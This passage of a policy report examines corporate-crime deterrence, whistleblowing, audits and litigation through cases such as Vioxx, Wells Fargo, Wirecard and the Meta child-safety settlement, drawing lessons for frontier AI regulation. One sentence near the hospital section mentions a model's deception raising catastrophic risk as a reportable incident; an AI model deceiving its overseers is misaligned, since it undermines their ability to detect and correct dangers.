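The quality of the research is also a problem. 3ie, which also rates reviews of evidence, gives Schell-Busey and colleagues a confidence level of "Low". Two years earlier, the same four researchers had published a more pessimistic review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), through the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of social policy. They could calculate an average effect for only 19 of 40 possible categories of treatment. Most of the averages suggested that treatment reduced crime but could have been due to chance,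 and some suggested that it increased crime. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to find that a treatment worked.

The reviews also differ on regulatory policy. In the 2014 review, it had a consistent effect only on individuals, and the results for companies were contradictory. In the 2016 review, it had a significant but inconsistent effect on companies. The conclusions changed so much in two years that they must depend on which studies the reviewers include and how they group them.

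CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, classifies corporate crime deterrence policies as "Ineffective" based on the Campbell review. The rating relies on 5 studies of laws, 10 of punishments and 18 of regulatory policies, and the average effect on companies was not significant in any of the three groups. The rating is too harsh, because the studies are too weak and varied to show that the policies have no effect. The 2016 finding on combined treatments comes from much the same research, so it gives only modest support for using several levers.

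### Whistleblowers in financial enforcement

Neither review covers whistleblowers in much detail. The most relevant data come from *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018), a study of American enforcement actions for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2012. Employees had blown the whistle in about 145 of 1,133 cases. In those cases, companies and their employees paid larger penalties and guilty executives received longer prison sentences.

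The published paper also finds that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. This result deserves less weight than the others because it was different in an earlier draft. Findings that depend on how researchers define a variable or choose controls often change between drafts.

These results fit the idea that whistleblowers help courts penalize fraud, but the cases with whistleblowers may have been worse to begin with. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frauds, 200 large ones each lead to a $100 million penalty and 800 small ones each lead to a $10 million penalty. Employees report 30% of the large frauds and 5% of the small ones. Even if their reports had no effect on the penalties, the average penalty would be $64 million in cases with a whistleblower and $24 million in the others.

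Call and colleagues adjust for observable differences between the cases, which should remove much of this distortion, but they can't adjust for what only insiders knew. An employee may speak up because the fraud is unusually blatant, and blatant fraud is easier to prove and attracts longer sentences with or without a whistleblower.

The sample also contains only cases that ended in enforcement, so it leaves out tips that regulators ignored, frauds that nobody discovered, and companies that stayed honest because they feared that employees would report them. The study is therefore better evidence that whistleblowers help once a case is under way than that they prevent wrongdoing.

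### When companies keep their safety promises

Cosmetic safety is hard to study because a researcher must observe both what a company promises and what it does. Short and Toffel (2010) did this for American factories in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. Under a federal programme, companies could disclose their own environmental violations and promise to police themselves in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 to see which factories then improved their compliance with the Clean Air Act.

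Factories were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor compliance records were also less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked worst for those that most needed to reform.

The finding about close surveillance is some of the better evidence for complements in the strict sense, because a promise to self-regulate led to more improvement where outside inspection was strong. The evidence is still weaker than an experiment, because the factories chose whether to join, and regulators may have watched some factories closely for reasons that also affected how those factories behaved.

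The finding about threats suggests the opposite. A company that makes a promise to escape punishment has what it wanted once the regulator accepts the promise. Laws like SB 53 may have the same problem, since a developer that writes a safety framework only because the law demands it resembles the factories that promised under threat. The comparison isn't exact, because SB 53 makes breaking the framework an offence, whereas the factories had promised more than the law required.

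In a later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from factories that had reported their own violations. On average this trust was justified, because the factories improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. But if companies keep their promises partly because they are watched, a regulator that responds to every promise with less surveillance may gradually make later promises less reliable. An AI regulator would face the same risk if it relaxed its checks on developers that reported incidents promptly.

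Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, as employers adopted anti-discrimination policies, formal complaint procedures and similar structures, judges increasingly treated the mere presence of these structures as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, often without asking whether they worked.

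Judges were most likely to do this when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something the judge couldn't observe directly, such as an employer's motives. Both conditions could easily apply to a lawsuit against a frontier developer. An injured individual would face one of the world's richest companies, and the judge would have to assess the quality of safety work that few outsiders understand, which is much harder than recognising a safety team, a published framework or a completed audit.

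Employment law differs from negligence law, and the study covers only disputes that ended in a written opinion, not settlements. A complaint procedure can also be evidence that an employer takes discrimination seriously, so some of the deference was probably justified. Still, the study shows that how judges apply a rule can matter as much as its wording. If judges treated audits as they treated complaint procedures, an audit would work almost like the safe harbour that California dropped from SB 813. Audits and liability would then obstruct each other, because each additional audit, even one that found nothing useful, would make it harder for victims to win.

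### Fear of lawsuits and incident reports

Hospitals are a good place to check whether fear of lawsuits suppresses incident reports, because they have run incident reporting systems for decades and American doctors know that patients may sue.

In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared reviews of patients' medical records with the hospitals' own incident reports. The reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

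Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to be the main reason events go unreported. According to hospital administrators, staff hadn't regarded 62% of the events as something they needed to report. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Administrators may not know, or may prefer not to say, that their staff are afraid. But when Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) asked Australian doctors and nurses directly, in *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*, the most common barrier was the lack of feedback after a report, which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses mentioned.

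A comparison between countries also suggests that liability has a limited effect on doctors' openness about errors. Patients sue doctors less often in Canada than in the United States, so Canadian doctors should be noticeably more open if fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle. *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues, 2006) surveyed more than 2,600 doctors and found similar attitudes in the two countries. American doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. However, the survey asked about telling patients, not about filing reports, and doctors may support disclosure in principle but avoid it in practice.

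Openness may not even increase the number of lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) found that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. There was no comparison group, and claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway, so the programme might not explain the whole drop.

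None of these studies isolates the effect of stricter or weaker liability on reporting. Together they suggest that liability is one of several obstacles to reporting, and probably not the largest in hospitals.

AI developers could be more sensitive to liability than hospital staff are. A nurse who files an incident report usually sends it to the hospital, not to the state, and often won't pay the damages if the patient sues. At a frontier developer, the company that would pay the damages also decides whether to report, probably on its lawyers' advice. It can also estimate what a report might cost in court much better than a nurse can. Staff may also fail to recognise an event as reportable, which is the most common problem in hospitals and could still arise at AI companies. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends on questions such as whether a model's deception materially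 increased catastrophic risk, and an engineer may not be able to tell from an odd log entry.

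## Case histories from drug regulation and finance

Doctors, like engineers, can fail to recognise an incident they ought to report. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are so common among older people that few doctors thought of blaming the drug. It stayed on sale for more than five years. Lawsuits and official inquiries later made public what its maker and its regulator had known, and when. Such records let researchers trace a single fact from one safeguard to the next and see where it stopped, which they can't do with statistics on many companies.

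### Vioxx

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to treat arthritis pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. Its scientists were discussing heart attacks well before the drug went on sale. In testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), the Stanford rheumatologist Gurkirpal Singh described internal emails from 1996 and 1997. At the time, staff worried that older painkillers might protect the heart and Vioxx would not. They discussed keeping people with weak hearts out of trials, and one warned that extra heart attacks among patients on Vioxx could "kill the drug".

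The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. According to Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, the original safety data covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared a high dose of Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients. Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not test that explanation because it had no placebo group.

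The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial that November. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021), points out that the article gave the risk of a heart attack on naproxen relative to Vioxx, so a roughly fivefold higher risk on Vioxx appeared as a relative risk of 0.2. The article also left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. In February 2001, an FDA reviewer noted that no placebo-controlled trial supported the naproxen theory. At an advisory meeting a week later, a leading cardiologist nonetheless suggested that naproxen explained at least part of the difference. By Berman's count, seven of the ten outside experts invited to the meeting had interests in the products of the companies under review.

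The FDA changed the label in April 2002, 22 months after it received the results. It had to negotiate the wording with Merck, because Congress didn't give it specific authority to require label changes until 2007. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Meanwhile, Merck was testing Vioxx against a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from the lawsuits to compare Merck's internal count of deaths in two of these trials with the count it gave the FDA.

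| | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |

The internal analysis included patients who had stopped taking the drug, and found that Vioxx tripled the risk of death. The report to the FDA apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment. Without those deaths, the risk was about 1.7 times as high, and Merck told the agency that it had found no specific increase.

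The FDA noticed a problem anyway, and in December 2001 it asked Merck whether the ethics boards overseeing the trials knew about the excess deaths. Merck replied that the differences were small and probably due to chance, that it hadn't told the ethics boards, and that the trial still under way had no independent safety board. That trial ran for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Merck sent the FDA the fuller death data in 2003, without a detailed analysis.

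In November 2004 Kweder told the Senate that all of Merck's trials of long-term use had included safety monitoring committees. Merck's letter, which the FDA had received almost three years earlier, contradicts this for at least one trial. The agency assumed that another check was in place despite having contrary information in its files.

Incident reporting did worst of all at revealing the heart attack risk from Vioxx. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. The first report naming Vioxx in their acute heart attack category arrived in late 2003. The number of reports didn't cross the usual threshold for an alert until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was off the market. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in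 the database happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the danger was public.

Patadia and colleagues then looked at ordinary health records from four European countries, which don't depend on a doctor suspecting the drug. These contained a strong signal by the third quarter of 2000. The method doesn't correct for other differences between patients, and getting access to the data might have taken up to a year. But *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal in British records. When patients were compared with their own earlier histories, the danger was visible within two years of launch.

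Graham had been studying Vioxx with the health provider Kaiser Permanente, partly with FDA money. In August 2004 his team found that high doses raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death to 3.7 times the risk with Celebrex, a rival drug. He testified that managers pressed him to soften his conclusions and that, on 22 September, one of them called the study "a scientific rumor". According to Kweder, colleagues questioned Graham's methods and he revised his conclusions voluntarily.

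Eight days after that meeting, Merck withdrew Vioxx because of another of its own trials, which tested whether the drug prevented colon polyps. This trial had both a placebo group and an independent safety board, which halted it when heart attacks and strokes rose after 18 months of treatment. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) confirms that the agency hadn't ordered the withdrawal, although Kweder credited it with insisting on long-term trials. Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States.

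### What the lawsuits uncovered

Liability did little to get Vioxx off the market, but it revealed much of what insiders had known. In December 2005, after a subpoena in the litigation, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an "expression of concern" about the VIGOR article. Berman reports that the journal's editors had known since 2001 that the article omitted three heart attacks. In 2005 they added that at least two of the Merck authors had known about the heart attacks in time to include them.

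Some of the researchers who analysed the court documents had worked for the people suing Merck. HealthDay reports that Kronmal was an expert witness for plaintiffs from 2005 to 2007, and that plaintiffs had also paid the researchers who wrote a companion study on ghostwritten articles. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) disclose in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that they took part in the litigation at the plaintiffs' request. One scientist told American Medical News (2008) that he had played a substantial role in preparing an article of his that the ghostwriting study criticised. The death counts are more reliable because they come from Merck's own memo and data files. Working for one side is more likely to have affected which documents the researchers chose and how they judged Merck's motives.

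Merck has always denied acting improperly. Its board commissioned a former federal judge to investigate. The investigation took 20 months, cost about $21 million and found that senior managers had "acted with integrity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* (2006). A securities lawyer told the newspaper that nobody should be surprised when a company's own counsel clears it.

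Juries mostly sided with Merck too. By November 2007 it had won 12 cases and lost five, according to Drug Store News. It then agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle with most of the 47,000 plaintiffs. California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits* puts that at about nine months of Merck's profits. Some analysts had expected the cost to reach $25 billion.

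Four years later Merck paid the government another $950 million and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The crime was promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion Dollars* (2011). Merck admitted no liability when it settled civil claims that it had misled people about the drug's heart risks (Medical Xpress, 2011). Prosecutors got a conviction for the violation that was easiest to define, although another had done most of the harm.

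The two payments total $5.8 billion, a little over two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. They came three and seven years after the drug left the market, so any deterrent effect was on later drugs.

Kesselheim and Avorn, in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), argue that lawsuits uncover dangers that regulators miss. They examined eight drugs and concluded that lawyers and their clients often serve as "drug safety researchers of last resort". An investigation and lawsuit by New York's attorney general led the manufacturer of the antidepressant Paxil to release trials showing a higher risk of suicide in adolescents. In the case of the cholesterol drug Baycol, discovery produced a memo that shows the company's incentive not to look for risks. A company official wrote that if the FDA asked for bad news, the company would have to hand it over, but "if we don't have it,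 we can't give it to them".

Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that were already involved in lawsuits, so their study can't show how often lawsuits reveal something useful. They also acknowledge that new trials and growing clinical experience contributed to the changes that followed. In one of their examples, liability kept information from the public. Eli Lilly paid $690 million in 2005 to settle more than 8,000 claims over the antipsychotic Zyprexa, on condition that documents about its side effects stayed secret. Some of the documents became public only because other Zyprexa lawsuits were still running.

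### Bendectin

Lawsuits can also drive a good drug off the market. Bendectin, a treatment for morning sickness, went on sale in the United States in 1956, and as many as 33 million women took it. In the late 1970s parents began to sue its manufacturer, Merrell, claiming that it caused birth defects. An FDA advisory panel found no good evidence for this in 1980, but Merrell stopped making the drug in 1983 because of the cost of defending it in court and insuring it. Kesselheim and Avorn, who generally favour litigation, describe Bendectin as probably safe and the lawsuits as scientifically flawed.

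About 3% of babies have a serious birth defect whatever their mothers take. Mothers took Bendectin in 33 million pregnancies, so about a million of their babies would have had a serious defect even if the drug was harmless. Each of those families had a sympathetic case and a plausible reason to blame the drug. Bendectin seemed to have an effect it didn't have because birth defects are common, whereas the frequency of heart attacks hid a real effect of Vioxx.

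The courts eventually corrected the mistake. Merrell won nearly all the cases, and in one of them, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court required federal judges to check that expert testimony rests on reliable methods. By then more than 30 studies had looked for a link. The FDA did not approve the same combination of ingredients again until 2013, which left American women without an approved version for 30 years. Merrell paid a great deal despite winning, and in the model of Buccirossi and colleagues, this is how false accusations weaken deterrence.

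### *Wyeth v. Levine*

One possible response to such jury errors is to let the FDA's approval settle the matter. The FDA took this position in 2006, declaring that its labelling decisions should override most state lawsuits over drug safety. The Supreme Court considered this position in the case of Diana Levine, a Vermont musician who lost her forearm to gangrene in 2000 after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The label warned of gangrene but didn't rule out the riskier method of injection that the clinic had used. A jury found the warning inadequate, but Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved it.

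*Drug Preemption and the Need to Reform the FDA Consultation Process* (Gilhooley, 2008) set out the dispute shortly before the Court ruled. The law professor Peter Schuck argued that the FDA handles scientific information better than courts do, so approval should bar lawsuits unless the company had failed to disclose something. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, and David Vladeck answered that the agency has adequate information only when it first approves a drug. Gilhooley cites figures that support them, showing that reports of side effects had risen by 146% in ten years with no increase in the staff to deal with them.

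In March 2009 the Court ruled for Levine, six to three. Federal rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without prior permission, so approval of the old label did not excuse the company unless there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger one. The majority added that state lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards". The dissenters objected that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients who benefit from the drug.

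A later case, *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), narrowed the exception. A manufacturer must now show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA refused to allow it. Approval therefore protects a company only against claims over dangers it disclosed, much as in the Texas rule on product design. The 2019 rule would not protect Merck's label for Vioxx, because the FDA hadn't seen the internal analysis of deaths, whereas a rule that approval alone bars lawsuits could have protected it. A company like Baycol's maker, which preferred not to learn bad news about its drug, couldn't use the exception either, although claimants would have less evidence against it.

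### Wells Fargo

In finance, the fake accounts at Wells Fargo show that a bank can have every recommended check and still keep harming its customers. Managers set sales targets so high that thousands of branch employees opened accounts and credit cards that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had an outside auditor, an internal audit department, a confidential ethics line and federal examiners assigned to it full time.

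The bank's own investigators saw the problem early. In a 2004 internal memo, they projected 680 cases of cheating on sales targets that year, up from 63 in 2000, according to a report that the bank's independent directors published in April 2017. The investigators suggested reducing or dropping the targets, but the bank kept them.

Employees did use the ethics line. In January 2010 an examiner from the bank's federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked the head of retail banking, Carrie Tolstedt, about 700 whistleblower complaints. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. She was in effect treating the large number of complaints as proof that the complaints system was healthy. The OCC's review of its own performance, also published in April 2017, found no evidence that examiners had pressed the bank to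 find the root cause.

Some employees who complained lost their jobs. In 2011 the bank dismissed a branch manager in Pomona, California, who had reported that her staff were opening accounts without customers' consent. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay about $577,000.

The auditors stayed satisfied because they didn't examine why there was so much cheating. Internal auditors checked whether the bank had procedures for catching and punishing cheats, and generally rated them effective. The outside auditor, KPMG, knew of the misconduct but judged that it made no material difference to the accounts. KPMG was probably right about that, since by September 2016 the bank had refunded about $2.6 million in fees, roughly a hundredth of 1% of its yearly profit.

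The facts began to have consequences when they reached people outside this system. In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation based on interviews with current and former employees. The Los Angeles city attorney, Mike Feuer, read it, opened an inquiry and sued Wells Fargo in May 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and county, the OCC and the federal consumer protection agency. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice in five years, a total its board learned only from the settlement. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to end federal investigations.

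The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had begun to examine Wells Fargo's sales practices before Los Angeles sued the bank, so the lawsuit may have sped up the regulator's response more than caused it. Even then, the OCC relied partly on what the bank chose to disclose. Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of Wells Fargo's retail bank, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. She had helped prepare a 2015 memo that left out how many employees had lost their jobs and how few suspicious cases the bank investigated.

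### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth more than €20 billion when it joined the country's main share index in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, and trustees supposedly held the cash from this business on Wirecard's behalf. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements every year for about a decade.

| Date | What came out | Response |
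|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | The *Financial Times* and investors betting against Wirecard question its accounts and conduct | The financial regulator, BaFin, has the investors investigated for market manipulation |
| Spring 2018 | Staff in Singapore report suspected forgery, and an outside law firm finds evidence of it | Head office takes control of the inquiry, and the in-house lawyer behind it, Pav Gill, later leaves |
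| January 2019 | The *Financial Times* publishes the Singapore allegations, using documents from Gill | BaFin bans new bets against the shares in February and files a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists in April. EY approves the 2018 accounts the same month |
| October 2019 | The paper publishes documents suggesting that many customers don't exist | Wirecard hires KPMG to carry out a special audit |
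| April 2020 | KPMG says it can't verify that revenue from the partner companies was real | Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, stays in his post |
| June 2020 | EY finds that documents confirming €1.9 billion in two Philippine banks are false, and refuses to approve the 2019 accounts | Wirecard files for insolvency on 25 June |

A bet against a company's shares makes money if their price falls, so these investors did have a reason to spread bad news. BaFin treated that motive as grounds for suspicion, but the same motive had led them to look closely at the company. With its ban, BaFin signalled to the market that the critics were the problem. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, had formally supported the ban.

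In November 2020 ESMA published a review of how Germany had supervised Wirecard's financial reports. In February 2019 BaFin had asked a private accounting panel to examine the company, and the panel still hadn't finished when Wirecard collapsed. ESMA found that BaFin and the panel had different ideas of who was supposed to deal with suspected fraud, so each could treat it as partly the other's responsibility. The same can happen whenever a law adds a second checker without saying what the first one must still do.

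The special audit succeeded where ordinary audits had failed. KPMG began with specific allegations and leaked documents, and it tried to trace particular payments to particular customers. EY was giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and for several years it accepted confirmations from a trustee without getting them directly from the bank. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. This suggests that whistleblowing and audits were complements here, since KPMG knew where to look because of the documents, and it turned a disputed newspaper story into a finding that investors couldn't dismiss. Wirecard agreed to the special audit only because public pressure was so strong.

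### What cases chosen for their failures can show

In all three scandals, an official body received an important warning years before the scandal ended. The FDA had the VIGOR results in 2000, the OCC knew of 700 complaints in 2010, and BaFin had seen detailed allegations by 2016. Better reporting to these agencies would therefore have achieved little unless they had also been readier to act. The situation finally changed when evidence emerged that the company couldn't explain away, such as a comparison with a placebo or a bank's statement that an account was false.

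But people write histories of Vioxx, Wells Fargo and Wirecard because the checks on them failed. Suppose 1,000 companies in one industry each hide a serious danger and the checks catch 990 of them early, while in another industry they catch only 500 of 1,000. A researcher who studies the scandals in either industry will find that the checks failed every time, and can't tell from the scandals alone which industry has the better system.

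Regulators' successes leave less of a record than their failures. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, began refusing to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. Historians know how much harm she prevented only because other countries allowed the drug and thousands of children there were born with severe defects. Without that evidence, her refusal would probably look like a bureaucratic delay.

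These histories can't provide the strict test for complements either, because nobody knows what Merck would have done without any threat of lawsuits. They are better evidence of how a series of linked mechanisms can fail than of how often that happens.

### How AI differs from medicines and finance

Merck needed FDA approval to sell Vioxx and had to keep sending the agency data afterwards, so Psaty and Kronmal could compare an official count of deaths with the internal one. California, New York and Illinois don't require frontier developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model, so a claimant who obtained a developer's private test results might have no official figure to compare them with. The lack of licensing does help claimants in one way, because a developer can't cite official approval as a defence, as Wyeth tried to do.

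Medicine and finance also have clearer standards. A trial can compare the number of heart attacks among patients taking a drug and patients taking a placebo, and an auditor can ask a bank whether €1.9 billion is in an account. An AI auditor often has no such test and can more easily accept too little evidence. Courts may also blame a chatbot for harm it didn't cause or clear one that did contribute. Popular chatbots have so many users that, as with Bendectin, some will come to harm soon after using one whether or not it contributed, and judges won't have 30 studies to consult as they did in that case.

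AI systems also change much faster than drugs. Vioxx was the same chemical in 2004 as in 1999, so every study of it remained relevant. In the 22 months the FDA took to change the label, an AI developer might replace its leading model several times. Documents from a lawsuit as long as the Vioxx litigation would describe models that hardly anyone still used, though they could reveal how the company's managers treat warnings.

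In other respects AI should be easier to check than a drug. Merck needed 18 months of treatment to see the danger in its polyp trial, and patients had heart attacks during that time. An auditor can run the same model thousands of times in a day without putting a patient at risk. Developers can also keep detailed logs of what their models do. Like the European health records, these logs can reveal a pattern nobody has thought to report, but only if the developer keeps them and lets an outsider search them.

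## Leaked documents and whistleblowers in lawsuits against technology companies

Leaked documents showed KPMG what to investigate at Wirecard, and they can also show people suing a company what to look for. American federal courts dismiss a lawsuit before discovery unless the complaint contains enough facts to make the claim plausible. An injured family rarely knows what a company's managers discussed, so without a leak the family's lawyers may never get to ask for the relevant emails.

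A leak might reveal a wrong that outsiders knew nothing about, prove that the company knew of a danger people already suspected, or merely attract attention. The best-documented case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because courts and investigators have had five years to follow up on one employee's disclosures.

### The Haugen documents

Frances Haugen joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, as a product manager in 2019. Before leaving in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from its internal network and gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper began publishing articles based on them that September. Facebook's researchers had written on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In another study, 6% of American teenagers who had thought about suicide traced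 those thoughts to Instagram.

Facebook replied that its critics had read the research selectively. It said that girls struggling with any of 11 other problems, such as loneliness, were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. The slides recorded only what teenagers believed, so they couldn't establish that Instagram had caused the harm, but they were better evidence of what the company knew. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health, and lawyers could now compare such statements with the company's research.

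Soon after the leak, in November 2021, Ohio sued on behalf of its public pension fund, claiming that Facebook had misled investors about harm to children. The claim rested almost entirely on the leak, because the investors said they had lost money when the articles drove down the share price. The same month, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) traces the states' 2023 federal lawsuit to that investigation. That autumn, the lawyer Matthew Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, which has since sued Meta on behalf of many families.

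Haugen's leak was only one reason for these suits. In May 2021, four months before the first article, a federal appeals court ruled in *Lemmon v. Snap* that families could sue over the design of an app. Until then, companies had usually defeated such claims with Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Families also sued TikTok, Snap and YouTube in the same litigation, though nobody had leaked a comparable collection of documents from those companies, so the families could probably have sued Meta without Haugen too. Her documents gave them early proof of what Meta knew, and gave the states a reason to investigate Meta before the other companies.

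### What the lawsuits added

State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, so they depend less on leaks than families do. The states' 2023 complaint was heavily redacted when first published, but a fuller version came out a month later. Internal documents from the investigation, and later from discovery, went well beyond what Haugen had copied.

| Issue | In Haugen's documents | Brought out by investigators and lawsuits |
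|---|---|---|
| Harm to mental health | Surveys in which teenagers blamed Instagram | An experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety |
| Children under 13 | A paper describing preteens as a valuable, untapped audience | More than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram between 2019 and 2023 |
| Safer designs | Research linking Instagram to body image problems | Messages about Zuckerberg's refusal to ban cosmetic surgery filters, which some staff had wanted to do |

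The experiment, called Project Mercury, matters most for judging whether Meta's product caused harm. Meta ran it with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 and then ended it. Lawyers for the families and school districts described the project in a brief that became public in November 2025, and accused Meta of burying evidence of harm. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. One weakness was that participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. Even so, an experiment is stronger evidence of cause than a survey, and the public learned of this one only through the litigation.

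A second insider, Arturo Béjar, explained what the company's published safety figures left out. Béjar, a former engineering director, had returned to Facebook as a consultant and worked on a survey of Instagram users. On the day Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021, he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about the results. Roughly one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week.

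Meta's public reports mostly measured views of rule-breaking posts as a share of all views, and the percentages were tiny. An auditor could have confirmed every figure in those reports and still learned little about what happened to teenagers. The figures were at least partly cosmetic, and it took someone who knew about a separate survey to point this out.

### The trials and the $17 billion settlement

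The first large trials were early in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said their apps had harmed her as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half in punitive damages. YouTube lost even though it had no leak on the scale of Haugen's, so plaintiffs can evidently win without one.

The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. New Mexico had begun its case with investigators who posed as children online, so that claim didn't come from a leak either. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

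The states' federal case was much larger. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide it before trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she found a trial was needed to settle factual disputes over whether Meta had deceived the public, designed its platforms harmfully and known about users under 13. She also ruled that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied.

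The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that insiders gave key testimony. Béjar told the court that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted. The states then questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app. Mosseri had publicly promoted it, but the states said few teenagers used it. If they are right, the feature is a good example of cosmetic safety.

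Jurors also saw an internal slide with the words "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The employee questioned about it didn't remember writing it. The parties presented a settlement to the judge the next morning. The slide probably didn't cause the settlement, because the terms were too detailed to negotiate overnight.

News reports give different figures for the deal. Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* puts the payment to the states that brought the case at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. Meta will pay it over ten years, and will pay more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar restrictions. JURIST's total of $18 billion probably includes a separate payment to Texas. Texas is not on the list of participating states in the California Attorney General's *Attorney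 General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) confirms that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on 26 August, the day the parties filed it.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing and the Oakland jury never reached a verdict, so the claims that it deceived the public remain allegations in that case. The deterrent effect is also uncertain. Meta makes about $16 billion in profit a quarter, so even the maximum payment is little more than three months' profit. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". Merck's settlement with Vioxx patients, by contrast, cost it about nine months' profit.

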